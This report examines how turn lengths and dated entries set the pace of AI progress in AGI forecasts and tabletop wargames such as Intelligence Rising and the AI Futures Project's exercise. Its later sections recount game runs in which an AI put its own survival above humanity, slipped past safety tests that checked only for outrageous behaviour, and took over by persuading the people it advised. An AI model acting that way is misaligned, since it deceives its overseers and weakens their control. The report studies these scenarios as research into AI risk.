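# How scenario formats set the pace of events in AGI forecasts and wargames

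## What sets the pace in a forecast, a scenario or a wargame

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. There is no record of its arrival to study, so people who want to prepare for it work with imagined versions. Forecasters estimate when AI will reach certain abilities, and scenario writers describe the years in which it does so. Game designers give players roles such as president or company head and ask what they would do next. All of them need a rule for how much AI improves in a given period. That rule is often built into what looks like a formatting choice, such as the length of a game's turns or the dates above a story's entries.

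Suppose that at the start of 2027 an AI can finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person one working day, and that the length of job it can finish doubles every six months. After eight doublings, at the end of 2030, it can finish jobs of 256 working days, about a year of a person's work.

In a game with two-year turns (a turn is one round of decisions), players would see this AI three times, when it can handle jobs of one day, 16 days and 256 days. They would make decisions twice. Each turn is long enough for them to attempt large projects, such as building a chip factory or negotiating a treaty. But they cannot react when the AI becomes able to handle jobs longer than a working week, around the end of February 2028, because the first turn still has ten months to run. By the time they see the AI again, it can handle jobs three times that long.

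A writer who describes the same trend in monthly entries has 48 of them, and the AI improves by about 12 per cent from one to the next. The reader can follow a sequence of events that the game skips, such as a laboratory noticing something in February, a minister hearing of it in May and the bill failing in October. But the writer, not the reader, makes every decision, and also has to find something worth reporting for each month.

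An end-year snapshot describes the world at one chosen date, such as the end of 2030, and mostly leaves out how it got there. It might describe an AI that does a year's programming unaided, along with the jobs, laws and armed forces of the time. Readers can then ask what a government should have ready by that date, but they can't tell how fast things changed along the way. If AI capabilities doubled every six months for four years, the snapshot would be the same as if they had stayed flat for three years and grown 256-fold in the fourth.

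### The clock

In this report, the clock is the rule that sets how much calendar time passes and how much AI improves in that time. Wargamers already use the word. In *Wargaming Strategic Linkage*, a study for the US Naval War College, Perla and Markowitz (2009) distinguish games that advance in moves from games that run on a continuous clock, but argue that the two are essentially the same. A move is a single tick of the clock, and a tick can last minutes or months.

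An AI game's clock has a second setting, the capability step, which is how much AI improves from one turn or dated entry to the next. (In written scenarios and models, the time-step is the interval between those points.) Together, the time-step and the capability step set the pace. If a step multiplies ability by S and takes T months, the doubling time is T divided by the base-2 logarithm of S. In the game above, S is 16 and T is 24, so the doubling time is 24/4, or six months. If the designer relabeled each turn "one year" and changed nothing else, the players would hold the same cards and meet the same AI at every turn, but the doubling time would drop to three months.

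Game time is the calendar time that passes in the imagined world. Play time is the hours that players spend in the room, and it is usually scarcer. Perla and Markowitz give the example of a 90-day war in which each day needs at least an hour of play. The game takes at least 90 hours unless the designer finds a reason to skip some days. AGI games have to skip a great deal. *Intelligence Rising* is a tabletop exercise, a discussion-based game in which people play decision-makers in a race between states and companies towards advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) counts almost 200 hours of play over 43 games, which is under five hours a game. Fitting the four invented years into a session of that length would leave little more than an hour for each year.

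Short play time also limits how many decisions players can make. The first tabletop version of *Intelligence Rising* allowed each team two policy actions per turn. Under that rule, a government in the two-turn game above would get four policy actions in four years. Perla and Markowitz (2009) argue more generally that the way people reach decisions limits how a game can treat time, and that the designer's treatment of time then limits the decisions people can make. *Wargame Pathologies* (Weuve, Perla and colleagues, 2004) covers how wargames go wrong.

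The pace of events can be assigned or calculated. The designer or author sets an assigned pace directly, as with the two-year turn, while a calculated pace follows from a model's other assumptions. The difference is one of degree, since a calculation has inputs too. Suppose human researchers without AI help would need two years to get from one milestone to the next (the human-only time), and AI help makes software research eight times faster (the progress multiplier). The calendar time is then three months, calculated from two numbers that someone chose.

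In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) use a more elaborate version of this sum, with ranges instead of single numbers and a multiplier that grows along the way. In December 2025 they added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment", which they consider unavoidable because there is too little evidence to extrapolate from. That month their group, the AI Futures Project, replaced the method with the *AI Futures Model* (2025), which calculates dates for both the automation of coding and what follows. It puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. Much of the change came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automatic, so revising a judgment about one input can shift a calculated pace by years.

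### Two engines

Whatever its format, an AGI scenario needs some process that drives events forward, and most use one of two.

An intelligence explosion is rapid AI progress caused by AI doing the research that improves AI. A company uses its AI to write code and run experiments, which speeds up the research and produces a better AI for the next round. Kokotajlo and Lifland concentrate on software because a company can use an improved algorithm almost at once to train its next AI, while an improved chip takes a long time to produce at scale. Diminishing returns and physical limits eventually slow this process. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a story in dated entries that shorten to single months as AI speeds up, calculates how soon that could happen with research that goes 100 times faster. If ordinary research would reach these limits in five to ten years, the faster research would reach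 them in 18 to 37 days. Forecasters call the period between AI that can automate much of AI research and AI far beyond human ability the takeoff.

Institutional diffusion is the spread of AI through firms, governments and armed forces, which is limited by how fast they can change. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described it in an essay of April 2025 and restated it in the newsletter they have since named after the essay, AI as Normal Technology. They divide the process from invention to effect into four stages. Developers create a capability, companies build products on it, users learn to work with the products, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the last can be very slow. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone can see the harm the delay does. Access is also a poor guide to use. Almost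 a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of its users turned to them on any given day. Narayanan and Kapoor expect gradual effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they tell readers not to count a disappointing new model as evidence in their favour.

One engine therefore sets the pace of what the best AI can do, and the other sets the pace of what people do with AI, so both timelines could be right for some years. The two camps come close to saying this in a joint essay of November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agree that AI will behave like a normal technology, with fairly gradual diffusion, until "strong AGI" exists. They define strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, which is a stricter standard than most definitions of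 AGI. They also agree that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about whether slow real-world processes can hold back fast AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think that nobody will build strong AGI inside a laboratory, because building it requires repeated feedback from the real world, which comes slowly. *AI 2027* forecasts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AIs fully automate AI research, most of which a company can do on its own computers.

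### Who uses which

AI-safety forecasters tend to include an intelligence explosion in their scenarios. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the project says it expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement in the next two to ten years.

National-security analysts and many economists lean towards diffusion. *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), from CNAS, a defence think tank in Washington, is typical in examining how the commercial incentives of AI firms shape the way capabilities "develop and diffuse across markets", and what that means for American security. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide deck for a World Bank conference, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". Narayanan and Kapoor describe their expectations about jobs as towards the aggressive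 end of what economists in the field believe. If they are right, many economists expect even less change.

These are tendencies, and a handful of documents cannot show how strong they are. National-security work that takes sudden change seriously is easy to find. The first problem in RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* is the sudden emergence of a decisive "wonder weapon", and the second is a shift in the balance of power as armed forces adopt AGI at scale. *AI National Security Scenarios*, the product of a workshop, urges governments to prepare for AGI or superintelligence within five years, and also warns that nations that adopt AI too slowly could decline. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, start from a race in which states expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, and consider how to get through that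 race without a war.

RAND's centre for the geopolitics of AGI has also held "hundreds of immersive simulations" for officials, company leaders and others, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. In the Day After exercises, RAND says, players act out a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee and have to recommend what the US government should do.

There are exceptions on the safety side too. The *AI 2027* team has since published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that it is a proposal, not a prediction. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote *AI 2027*, and the AI Futures Project now offers to run its tabletop exercise for anyone who asks.

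Some authors vary what sets the pace instead of choosing one driver. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures* has five core scenarios, which differ in whether automated research drives rapid growth or progress levels off into narrower tools, and in whether one actor or several control the technology. Each scenario has two endings. Readers who compare the scenarios can at least see which assumptions set the pace.

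### The claim about formats

One explanation for the split between the camps is that their formats push them apart. On this view, dated stories and turn-based games nudge AI-safety forecasters towards explosive trajectories, while the formats that national-security analysts prefer nudge them towards slow ones. That is really three claims:

1. The format assigns a pace. The length of a turn, the interval between entries or the choice of a single year settles how fast AI improves before anyone has argued for that speed.
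2. Conclusions depend on that pace. If the designer changed the clock and left everything else alone, the players or readers would arrive at different advice.
3. People carry the pace away as a belief. They leave the game, or finish the story, expecting the real world to move at about the speed of the imagined one.

Each of these can be true while the next is false. A designer might assign a pace in a game whose main lesson, such as that rival governments do not trust each other's promises, would be the same at any speed. A pace can also matter a great deal to a story without anyone, including the authors, adopting it as a forecast. In *AI 2027*, AIs go from mostly doing a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at every task within the single year 2027. Its authors thought it plausible that this would happen up to about five times slower or faster, or anywhere from ten weeks to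 five years. They also said that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were later. By November 2025, three of them had median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Finding out whether readers make the same allowances would require evidence about readers.

A rival explanation is that people pick the format that suits the pace they already expect. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the *AI 2027* team keeps asking them what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045, and regards the lack of a concrete scenario as a fault in their framework. They reply that forecasting by scenario is "only a meaningful activity within their worldview", meaning the *AI 2027* team's. If most authors choose this way, those who expect fast change will write monthly entries and those who expect slow change will write essays about adoption, even if the format has no effect on what anyone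 expects.

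## How the length of a turn works in wargame design

Designers of military wargames try to choose a turn length that suits the decisions their players have to make. But the commanders and officials in a game decide at such different speeds that a turn that suits one may be far too short for another. A pilot in combat decides almost instantly, while a president usually waits for staff to collect information and brief it upwards through a series of meetings, and may change the overall course of a war only every few weeks or months.

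Perla and Markowitz describe these different speeds as decision waves. They start from the OODA loop, a model by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd in which a decision-maker repeatedly observes, orients, decides and acts. Because the world keeps changing during each loop, they picture it as a wheel rolling along a time line. A point on the rim of a wheel of radius *a* traces a series of arches. Each arch is 2π*a* long, which represents the time between decisions, and 2*a* high, which represents the amount of information the decision-maker has to digest before each one. A bigger wheel makes longer and taller arches, so in this picture the slowest decision-makers also have the most information to digest. The curve is only an illustration, and its units of information are arbitrary.

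Waves of different lengths overlap. While leaders work out new guidance, their forces carry on under the old, and the situation changes. Churchill and Roosevelt decided to invade Sicily while their armies were still fighting in Tunisia. A game that froze the fighting whenever the leaders conferred would leave out this delay.

The same mismatch explains why the 90-day war needs 90 hours of play. The players at the top have only three decision cycles of about 30 days each, so each cycle takes 30 hours to play while the fighting below them goes on day by day. Perla and Markowitz add that a larger staff doesn't solve this and may make it worse, since more people have to coordinate. One of the wargamers they interviewed called it a "way the world works" problem.

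Slow play can test an assumed pace. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) describes a 1905 British Army game about a war between Germany and France, which lasted five months with planning in real time. The Admiralty had expected to ship the army across the Channel in seven days. In the game the crossing took 34 days because too few transports were available, and France was beaten before the British could intervene. The game thus replaced an assigned pace with a calculated one. If the designer had covered the crossing in a single turn, the umpires would have had to accept the Admiralty's figure or make up another.

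### Ways to cover more time

Few sponsors can spare five months, so designers have found ways to cover more game time in less play time. Each has a cost.

**Telescoping time** means changing the length of a turn when the players move to a different level of decision. In the board game *Jutland*, players move fleets around the North Sea in turns of several hours. When the fleets meet, the same players command individual ships in turns of a few minutes. They go back to the longer turns when the next one is due. This works best in small games, where the same people can play both levels.

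One drawback of changing the turn length during a game is that players can learn things from the change that they would not know in reality. Weuve and colleagues mention a naval officer who played NAVTAG, a computerised training game, with the ship's radars switched off. When the turns dropped from two minutes to 30 seconds, the officer knew missiles were coming, turned on the radars and fired at the missiles. If the designer of an AGI game shortened the turns as AI research sped up, players would get a similar warning that takeoff had begun.

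**Common time** keeps everyone on the same clock, which can run faster than real time. Some players end up frantic while others have nothing to do. Briefings and arguments take the same amount of real time at any game speed. Perla and Markowitz describe a regional commander who plans an operation around two aircraft carriers while the national leaders are still debating whether to take one away. If their decision arrives late, the umpires must either remove a carrier without warning the commander or cancel the orders and delay everyone. Changes of speed also confuse people. A two-hour session might represent two hours of war in the morning and two days in the afternoon.

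US Marine Corps wargamers deal with this by having the lowest-level players work ahead of everyone else. Players from both sides sit with the umpires and agree on the likely results of the plans already made. In a large game, they need to stay at least a couple of days of game time ahead of the level above.

**Time jumps** skip the quieter periods. Perla and Markowitz tell a cautionary story about a US Air Force general named Link, who took part in a large computer-driven game. At the end of one day, the air players told the game's staff to keep bombing the enemy in certain places. Overnight the staff moved the clock forward several weeks, during which the enemy changed direction and advanced on a friendly capital. When Link asked what the air force had been doing meanwhile, the staff replied that it had followed its instructions and kept bombing the positions the enemy had left.

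A jump in time can go better if the designers prepare for it. Staff at CNA, the US research organisation where Perla and Markowitz worked, did this for a game about a humanitarian emergency. They listed the main courses of action players might choose and worked out the consequences of each beforehand. The players chose something close enough to one of these that the staff could move the clock forward several months and explain what had happened. This method gives players less freedom, because a choice that nobody foresaw has no prepared outcome.

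**Next-event sequencing** moves the clock to the next point when someone has to make a decision. In a game that a source at the US Naval War College described to Perla and Markowitz, each side wrote orders for a long period, perhaps four weeks, and the umpires looked for when the two plans would seriously collide. If that came after three weeks, they stopped there and asked for new orders. This let the players make the decisions themselves, but it used up turns faster than planned. Near the end of the session, the organisers told the umpires to play through the remaining decision points themselves, and the players objected.

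Perla and Markowitz recommend that the designer divide the game into moves in advance and let events drive the play within each one. For instance, a game could have one move for each of the six phases into which US military doctrine then divided a conflict. A turn of this kind is defined by its subject rather than by a fixed length of calendar time.

All these techniques are limited by the schedule of a professional wargame, which ends after, say, three days because the participants have to go home, whether or not play has finished. In an appendix to the study by Weuve and colleagues, Robert Rubel of the Naval War College writes that when time runs short, directors almost always skip ahead instead of stopping early. The umpires then have to assume what the players would have decided in the gap, and the game becomes "a sort of story told by the umpires". Rubel thinks game reports rarely, if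 ever, mention this. As one remedy, Rubel proposes ending some games before they have met all their objectives and scheduling another that starts where they stopped.

### What the handbooks advise

The official handbooks cover time in less detail. The UK Ministry of Defence requires time to pass in a wargame, so that players face the consequences of their decisions. It lists turn length as one of a dozen things designers can vary, with a range from real time to "cycles of months or even years".

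Its case studies show that turn length varies widely in practice. Planners in Afghanistan in 2011 used month-long turns to test campaign plans. Teams that test the future structure of the British armed forces choose a turn length to suit each analysis, and usually play three or four turns a day. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the US Joint Staff had a commercial board game adapted to the crisis. Its planners played an entire war in two turns, with almost no American losses. Two turns can be enough if the main question is who would win and with what losses.

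A 2008 game at Chatham House, a London think tank, had no fixed turn length. Its players negotiated over Palestinian refugees and could let meetings run on. The main finding was that the real parties had done too little technical preparation for such talks, which would be useful to know regardless of the game's pace.

NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* warns designers against fitting in too many turns, because players need time to think, but tells them to include enough for players to face the consequences of their decisions. A turn can last from a few minutes to several days, and the handbook recommends test games to find out what works. This advice is about play time, and it would be the same whether an hour of play stood for a week or a decade.

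Weuve and colleagues list a scenario that is "too short" among the ways a wargame can fail, meaning that its game time ends before the results of the players' actions can appear. For example, if players set up a training programme that takes three years to produce its first graduates, and the game covers two years, they will see only the programme's costs.

### Decisions per doubling

In a 90-day war, the weapons barely change between one turn and the next. In an AGI game the technology may change more than anything else, so turn length has an additional effect. A simple ratio captures it:

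**decisions per doubling = actions per turn × doubling time ÷ turn length**

The length of a turn affects how many decisions a team can make in the time it takes AI capability to double. Suppose that capability doubles every four months and that each team gets two actions per turn, as in the first tabletop version of *Intelligence Rising*. In a two-year turn, capability doubles six times, so the AI becomes 64 times as capable, and each team makes only one decision for every three doublings. In a three-month turn, the AI becomes about 1.7 times as capable, and each team makes decisions at a rate of about 2.7 per doubling.

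The table repeats the same calculation for other turn lengths. The last column shows how long it would take to play through four years at four turns a day, the upper end of the rate in the British force-testing games.

| Turn length | Growth in AI capability per turn | Decisions per doubling | Turns in four years | Days of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 64-fold | 0.33 | 2 | ½ |
| 1 year | 8-fold | 0.67 | 4 | 1 |
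| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.3 | 8 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 2.7 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 8 | 48 | 12 |

AI improves at the same rate in every row, but the length of a turn changes how players experience it. With two-year turns, a government that carefully designs a rule for today's AI can't act again until AI is 64 times as capable. Its players could reasonably conclude that technology moves too fast for governments to control. With three-month turns, they could see the rule starting to fail and amend it. Long turns can therefore make AI seem faster and governments more helpless. A designer might still choose them because shorter turns make the game longer, as the last column shows, and few officials can spare four days, let alone twelve.

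Longer turns make AI progress slower if the designer fixes the capability step first, because the same improvement is then spread over more time. But if the designer starts from a forecast of how fast AI will improve in calendar time, longer turns mean bigger steps and fewer chances to respond.

If a designer relabels the length of a turn, the doubling time changes but the number of decisions players make per doubling does not. That number is the actions per turn divided by the doublings per turn. A 64-fold step is six doublings, so players with two actions per turn make 0.33 decisions per doubling, whether the designer calls the turn three months or two years.

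### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio counts all decisions as equal, but they aren't. Players can build a whole chip factory in a two-year turn but might only choose the site in a three-month one. A decision can also stay in effect for a long time. A government might require a licence for any AI above a certain capability, and the order would apply mid-turn without further action from the players. But this relies on umpires applying the order as the players intended, and General Link's umpires followed an order to the letter after the reason for it had gone.

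A designer could also keep the two-year turn and allow 16 actions in it. That gives 2.7 decisions per doubling, as many as with three-month turns and two actions. But the players would have to commit to all 16 actions after a single look at the AI. With three-month turns, they get a new look after every two actions, so they can correct mistakes.

A higher ratio isn't always more realistic, either. Two actions every three months add up to 32 over four years. If each action is a major law, that is probably more than most legislatures could pass, and the game would make governments seem faster than they are. For a company that can release a new model every few months, two actions in two years would be far too few. Decision waves matter here as much as they do in a war. If everyone has the same turn length and the same number of actions, the laboratory and the legislature move at the same speed,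 and players don't experience how much their speeds differ in reality.

Designers can restore that difference by letting some teams act more often than others. The UK Ministry of Defence notes that changing the order of play can let one side get inside the other's decision-making cycle. In a game with three-month turns, the laboratory might act every turn, a regulator every second turn and the legislature every fourth. If AI capability doubled every four months, it would grow eightfold between the legislature's turns.

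## Games that play through the arrival of AGI

Two tabletop exercises have each taken players through the arrival of AGI dozens of times, at very different paces. One turn of *Intelligence Rising* covers two years. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, superhuman AI arrives after about nine months of game time unless the players act to delay it.

### Intelligence Rising

The idea came from a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017, which included Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes the early games that followed. Players could try almost anything, and a facilitator decided what happened. Sessions had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years, with starting dates from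 2020 to 2028. One game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union, reached 2035. Unemployment was 17 per cent, but most people were content because of social services such as a basic income. An AGI existed, and estimates of the chance that it was safe ranged from 25 to 75 per cent.

The later, structured version has four teams: the US government, the Chinese government and a technology company from each country, such as Alphabet and Tencent. The teams negotiate at the start of each turn. Each team then commits to two policy actions and divides up its AI research effort without knowing the others' choices, and the facilitator resolves all the choices at once. Policy actions can range from a visa scheme to a naval blockade, and teams can keep them secret.

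Research follows a technology tree, a chart of which advances a team needs before it can attempt the next. In the 2020 version, a team rolled one die for each unit of "talent" it put into a project. The later online version has two lanes, one for language and models of the world and one for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. The tree has four levels, and the highest is "radically transformative AI", which would change life as much as farming or the steam engine did. One of its two forms is AGI, which in this game means an AI agent that pursues goals.

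The pace is partly assigned and partly calculated. The designers fixed the length of a turn and the number of levels, but the players' choices affect how fast they climb those levels. A company that recruits more researchers moves up sooner, and a Chinese blockade of Taiwan's chip exports slows the American companies.

CSER says a session usually lasts about four hours, including introductions, and that games often span 10 to 14 years. With two years per turn, that makes five to seven turns of at most 34 to 48 minutes each. A government gets one policy action per game year, or 10 to 14 in total. US presidential elections come every second turn, so a game has only two or three. A die roll decides each election, adjusted for factors such as unemployment and foreign interference.

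### Why the governments fall behind

Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The evidence is mostly the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the study. They had filled in a report form after only 17 of the games and written client reports for about a quarter of them. A fourth author, who had not run any games, gave the facilitators their old forms to refresh their memories. The three then separately listed their answers to three agreed questions and worked together to sort them into groups.

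The facilitators listed their answers separately, which gives some protection against groupthink, but they had been swapping lessons for years. They also decided what the players' actions achieved, and they acknowledge "pushing narratives in particular directions". Most of the players had some knowledge of AI. In at least 39 games, some players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. The groups included four AI companies, seven think tanks or charities and many classes of students. No government department is listed, unless it is among the three groups marked "other", so the people who played governments were mostly guessing how governments behave.

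One of the study's main findings is that government policy was slow and usually reactive. Government teams worried about misinformation and data rules while companies were already automating jobs on a large scale or nearing the top of the technology tree. Global stability fell as unsolved problems piled up. In a typical example, it dropped from seven out of ten at the start to two or three by the fourth turn.

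Companies outrun governments in the game partly because its rules assume they will. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that regulators took decades to catch up with cars and more than ten years with social media, so they designed the game to have companies race ahead and create problems unless governments regulate or plan early. The game therefore can't provide independent evidence that companies outrun governments.

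The turn structure then widens the gap in three ways.

1. **Every reply is late.** Suppose a company releases a disruptive product in the second turn. Unless the company mentioned its plans during negotiations, the government learns of the product when the facilitator announces the results, and can respond only in the third turn. A government that reacts as fast as the rules allow is still about two years behind. Real governments are often slower than that, but in an emergency they can act within weeks.

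2. **Governments run out of actions.** Suppose that AI creates three new problems per turn and that it takes one policy action to deal with each. A government that spends both its actions on them falls one problem further behind every turn, and has nothing left for planning ahead. Companies have only two policy actions as well, but they make most of their progress through research, which has a separate allowance.

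3. **Elections use up a large share of what remains.** The US team has four policy actions in a presidential term. If it spends one on getting its party re-elected, that is a quarter of everything it does in four years. The facilitators saw US teams do this, particularly in the turn before an election.

The rules explain less about what the governments chose to do. A team with two actions could use one to license the most advanced AI and the other to fight misinformation. Many teams used both on problems they could already see, and the facilitators thought players struggled to come up with effective regulations. Some governments that had acted firmly on AI safety early in the game later lost interest and turned to other goals. A shortage of actions would push players towards urgent problems, but it wouldn't make them lose interest in a policy that was working.

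In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree" of measures for governing advanced AI, but the study leaves out the games that used it. Comparing those games with the 43 in the study would help show whether government players had lacked ideas or time. A direct test of the effect of turn length would keep AI's calendar speed the same and halve the length of each turn, so that players made twice as many decisions over the same amount of AI progress. The 43 games don't allow that comparison because their core rules barely changed over the four years. They show that people given one policy action a year cannot keep up with fast AI, but they are weak evidence about real governments, which can take many actions in a year.

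### What two-year turns do to the endgame

More than one team often reached radically transformative AI on the final turn. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe this as "winners take all", in contrast to the usual "winner takes all". But two-year turns make ties likely. If one company would finish six months ahead of another, and the first is equally likely to finish at any point in a turn, the chance that both finish in the same turn is 1 − 6/24, or 75 per cent. With three-month turns it would be zero. If AI improves slowly, a six-month lead might not matter, and it would be right to treat the result as a tie. But in the AI Futures exercise, six months is two-thirds of the time between the start of play and superhuman AI.

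The American and Chinese teams also often tried to agree on terms as the race neared its end, but these rushed talks usually failed to satisfy both sides. The last turn represents two years, which is long enough to negotiate some treaties, but the players had well under an hour. The session's schedule may therefore have caused some of these failures.

Other results are harder to attribute to the clock. No team that built radically transformative AI chose to delay using it because of safety concerns, although the facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game. Many of these players knew about AI risk, and some had spent the session lecturing governments about it. The victory conditions and the approaching end of the game seem more likely causes than the length of a turn, since waiting may lose a team the race and players never have to live with the results of a bad risk.

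### Faster than the designers expected

When the designers built the first official version in 2019, they made AI progress faster than their own median estimates. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, they wanted the geopolitics to stay familiar and players to come away thinking that progress might be faster than they had expected.

The second reason could apply to any designer, even one who doesn't want to persuade anybody. If AGI takes 30 years to arrive, players have to imagine the leaders, alliances and wars of the 2050s before they can decide anything about AI. The game would also need 15 two-year turns, which would take ten hours at 40 minutes each. A faster pace solves both problems. Practical needs clearly led these designers to choose a faster pace than they expected in reality. This is evidence against the view that people simply choose a timescale that fits the pace they already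 expect, although these designers also wanted to draw attention to the possibility of rapid change.

Looking back in 2024, the designers found "to our chagrin" that the sped-up pace, which they had not meant as a forecast, had been more accurate than their original expectations. They based this on their own judgment rather than a scored comparison of predictions and results, and by then they could check only the early part of the technology tree. They also name things the game missed, such as the role of small start-ups in developing the most innovative AI. Their experience is a good reason not to dismiss a game because its pace looks exaggerated. But a game that is right about the technology could still be wrong about governments, whose speed depends on a different set of rules.

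While the AI Futures Project was writing *AI 2027*, a similar gap opened between the story's date for the intelligence explosion and Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, his median moved from 2027 to 2028. The team kept 2027, still his most likely year, partly "because it would be annoying to change". The group's tabletop exercise then followed the story's timetable.

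### The AI Futures Project's exercise

The exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a session with about a dozen players, including a US president, a chief of staff and one person who represented everyone working on AI safety. Adler played the AI. Dice decided the AI's values, which were not evil but put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity. Each 30-minute round stood for a few months, and between rounds the AI improved at the pace described in *AI 2027*.

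Play starts in April 2027 of that story. An American company has just built a superhuman coder, an AI that programs better than the best human programmers, and China has stolen a copy. At the story's pace, superhuman AI arrives by the end of the year. If each round covers three months, the players have three rounds, or an hour and a half of play, before then.

The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page explains why the game starts there. The team considers April 2027 the last point in its story that is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". It thinks major governments are unlikely to intervene before someone automates research engineering, and no AI company is likely to become secure enough soon to keep China out. After that point, it expects governments to consider extreme moves.

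This is a sensible way to spend four hours if those predictions are right. But players cannot test them, because governments have already failed to act when the game starts. Players also cannot use anything that takes years to work, such as a new chip factory, a treaty with a tested inspection system or a generation of technically trained officials. In *Intelligence Rising*, they can start on these several turns before AGI. Its facilitators thought the best chance of a good outcome was to recognise the problem early, build trust over years and then sign treaties with strict verification. A game that starts nine months before superintelligence leaves no time for this, so its players will naturally look for emergency measures.

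The time between the start of play and superintelligence probably matters more than the calendar year. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a story on the AI Futures Project's blog, says that many of its events would likely unfold similarly in 2030 or 2035, because the story depends more on the speed of takeoff than on when takeoff begins. Moving the tabletop exercise to 2030 would give players a few new laws and leaders, but they would still have only three rounds. Starting five years before superintelligence would give them about 20.

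### "Plan A" and "Optimal China"

Two variants of the exercise each make one government more competent, and more worried about AI, than the organisers expect it to be in reality. In a run similar to "Plan A", this was the American government, which led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily. "Optimal China" instead changed the Chinese government, which regarded both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. The AIs easily won that version.

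A player who took part in both runs attributed much of the difference to bargaining power. If talks over a pause fail, the United States can carry on and probably win the race, at some risk that AI takes over. China is likely to lose the race, so it will accept almost any deal that gives it a share of the future. In the Plan A run, China could not even persuade economic partners such as Brazil to back its counterproposal, because they feared opposing the United States. When China wanted a pause, it had little to offer. It was ahead on safety and could put all its resources into closing the gap in computing power, but neither helped if the American government and the leading laboratory weren't worried about a takeover.

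The other explanation was that play started late, about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to act. Kokotajlo thought China could still have played more boldly, and wanted to see another attempt in which it pushed for a deal early.

The United States could refuse a pause because China's position was weak, and China could do little about the refusal because the game started so late. Computing power and alliances take years to build, so with nine months to go, China was stuck with what it had on the first day. The United States lacked the will to pause, which a single decision could change. A late start therefore hurts the weaker side more. If the Plan A run began equally late, it shows that nine months can be enough for a government that already has the power to get its way.

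But an earlier start might not have helped China, because the United States could have used the extra years to extend its lead and might still have had no interest in a deal. The organisers could test this by running four versions, with either the American or the Chinese government seeking a pause and either nine months or five years to go. If China failed as often with five years as with nine months, its bargaining position would be the main cause. If it usually succeeded with five years, the main cause would be the late start.

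They would need several runs of each, because luck and the choice of players matter too. In the Optimal China run, the AI wanted power but accepted some ethical limits. The American laboratories missed this because their safety tests checked mainly for outrageous behaviour, which this AI avoided. The player also concluded that AIs can take over early in the game through persuasion, since everyone important soon has an AI adviser. Such an AI would have been dangerous whichever country wanted the pause.

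### How the game and the story feed each other

The AI Futures Project drew on early tabletop exercises to write *AI 2027*, which then set the pace of later exercises. The team forecast the technical pace separately, which makes this process less circular. Players in a four-hour game learn nothing about how quickly AI can improve itself, but they can contribute ideas about how people might behave. A player in one of the earlier games remembered them as a source of non-obvious things that might happen along the way.

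But players' behaviour also depends on pace. Suppose players in the early games had only months to respond, and left most decisions to the leading company because they had no time to set up anything else. The writers could reasonably put that into their story. If new players then face the same timetable and do the same thing, the story will look like a correct prediction, even though both results came from the same assumption about time. Running more games at the same speed would not reveal the problem.

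The project also reports that most runs end with superintelligence. The game's clock leads to superintelligence unless players intervene, so this result shows only that players rarely stopped it. It is not evidence of whether or when superintelligence will arrive.

### Finer and slower clocks

Other groups have changed how much game time each turn covers, although not always in a way that slows AI down. *AI Endgame Simulation Game (ai-2027 Tabletop Exercise)*, posted in 2025 by an organiser who goes by the name Parzival, advertised a session in Munich in which each ten-minute turn covered one month, starting in May 2027. Players were asked to spend at least ten minutes on the *AI 2027* website beforehand. If the rounds in Adler's session stood for three months, each month of game time took ten minutes to play in both games. The Munich players would have had three times as many turns in which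 to respond to events, but a third as long to discuss each response.

Sentient Futures, which works for the welfare of all sentient beings, adapted the exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw in September 2025. The scenario in the *AGI × Animals Wargame* began in January 2029. Participants played four rounds in three hours, and AGI arrived after the second. In the game, vegan employees of an AI company went on strike over the use of its technology in farming. The strike worked briefly, until AGI made the strikers replaceable and the US government had them fired. One participant said that normal campaigning "didn't have time to play out", and the organisers also concluded that public pressure had too little time to build.

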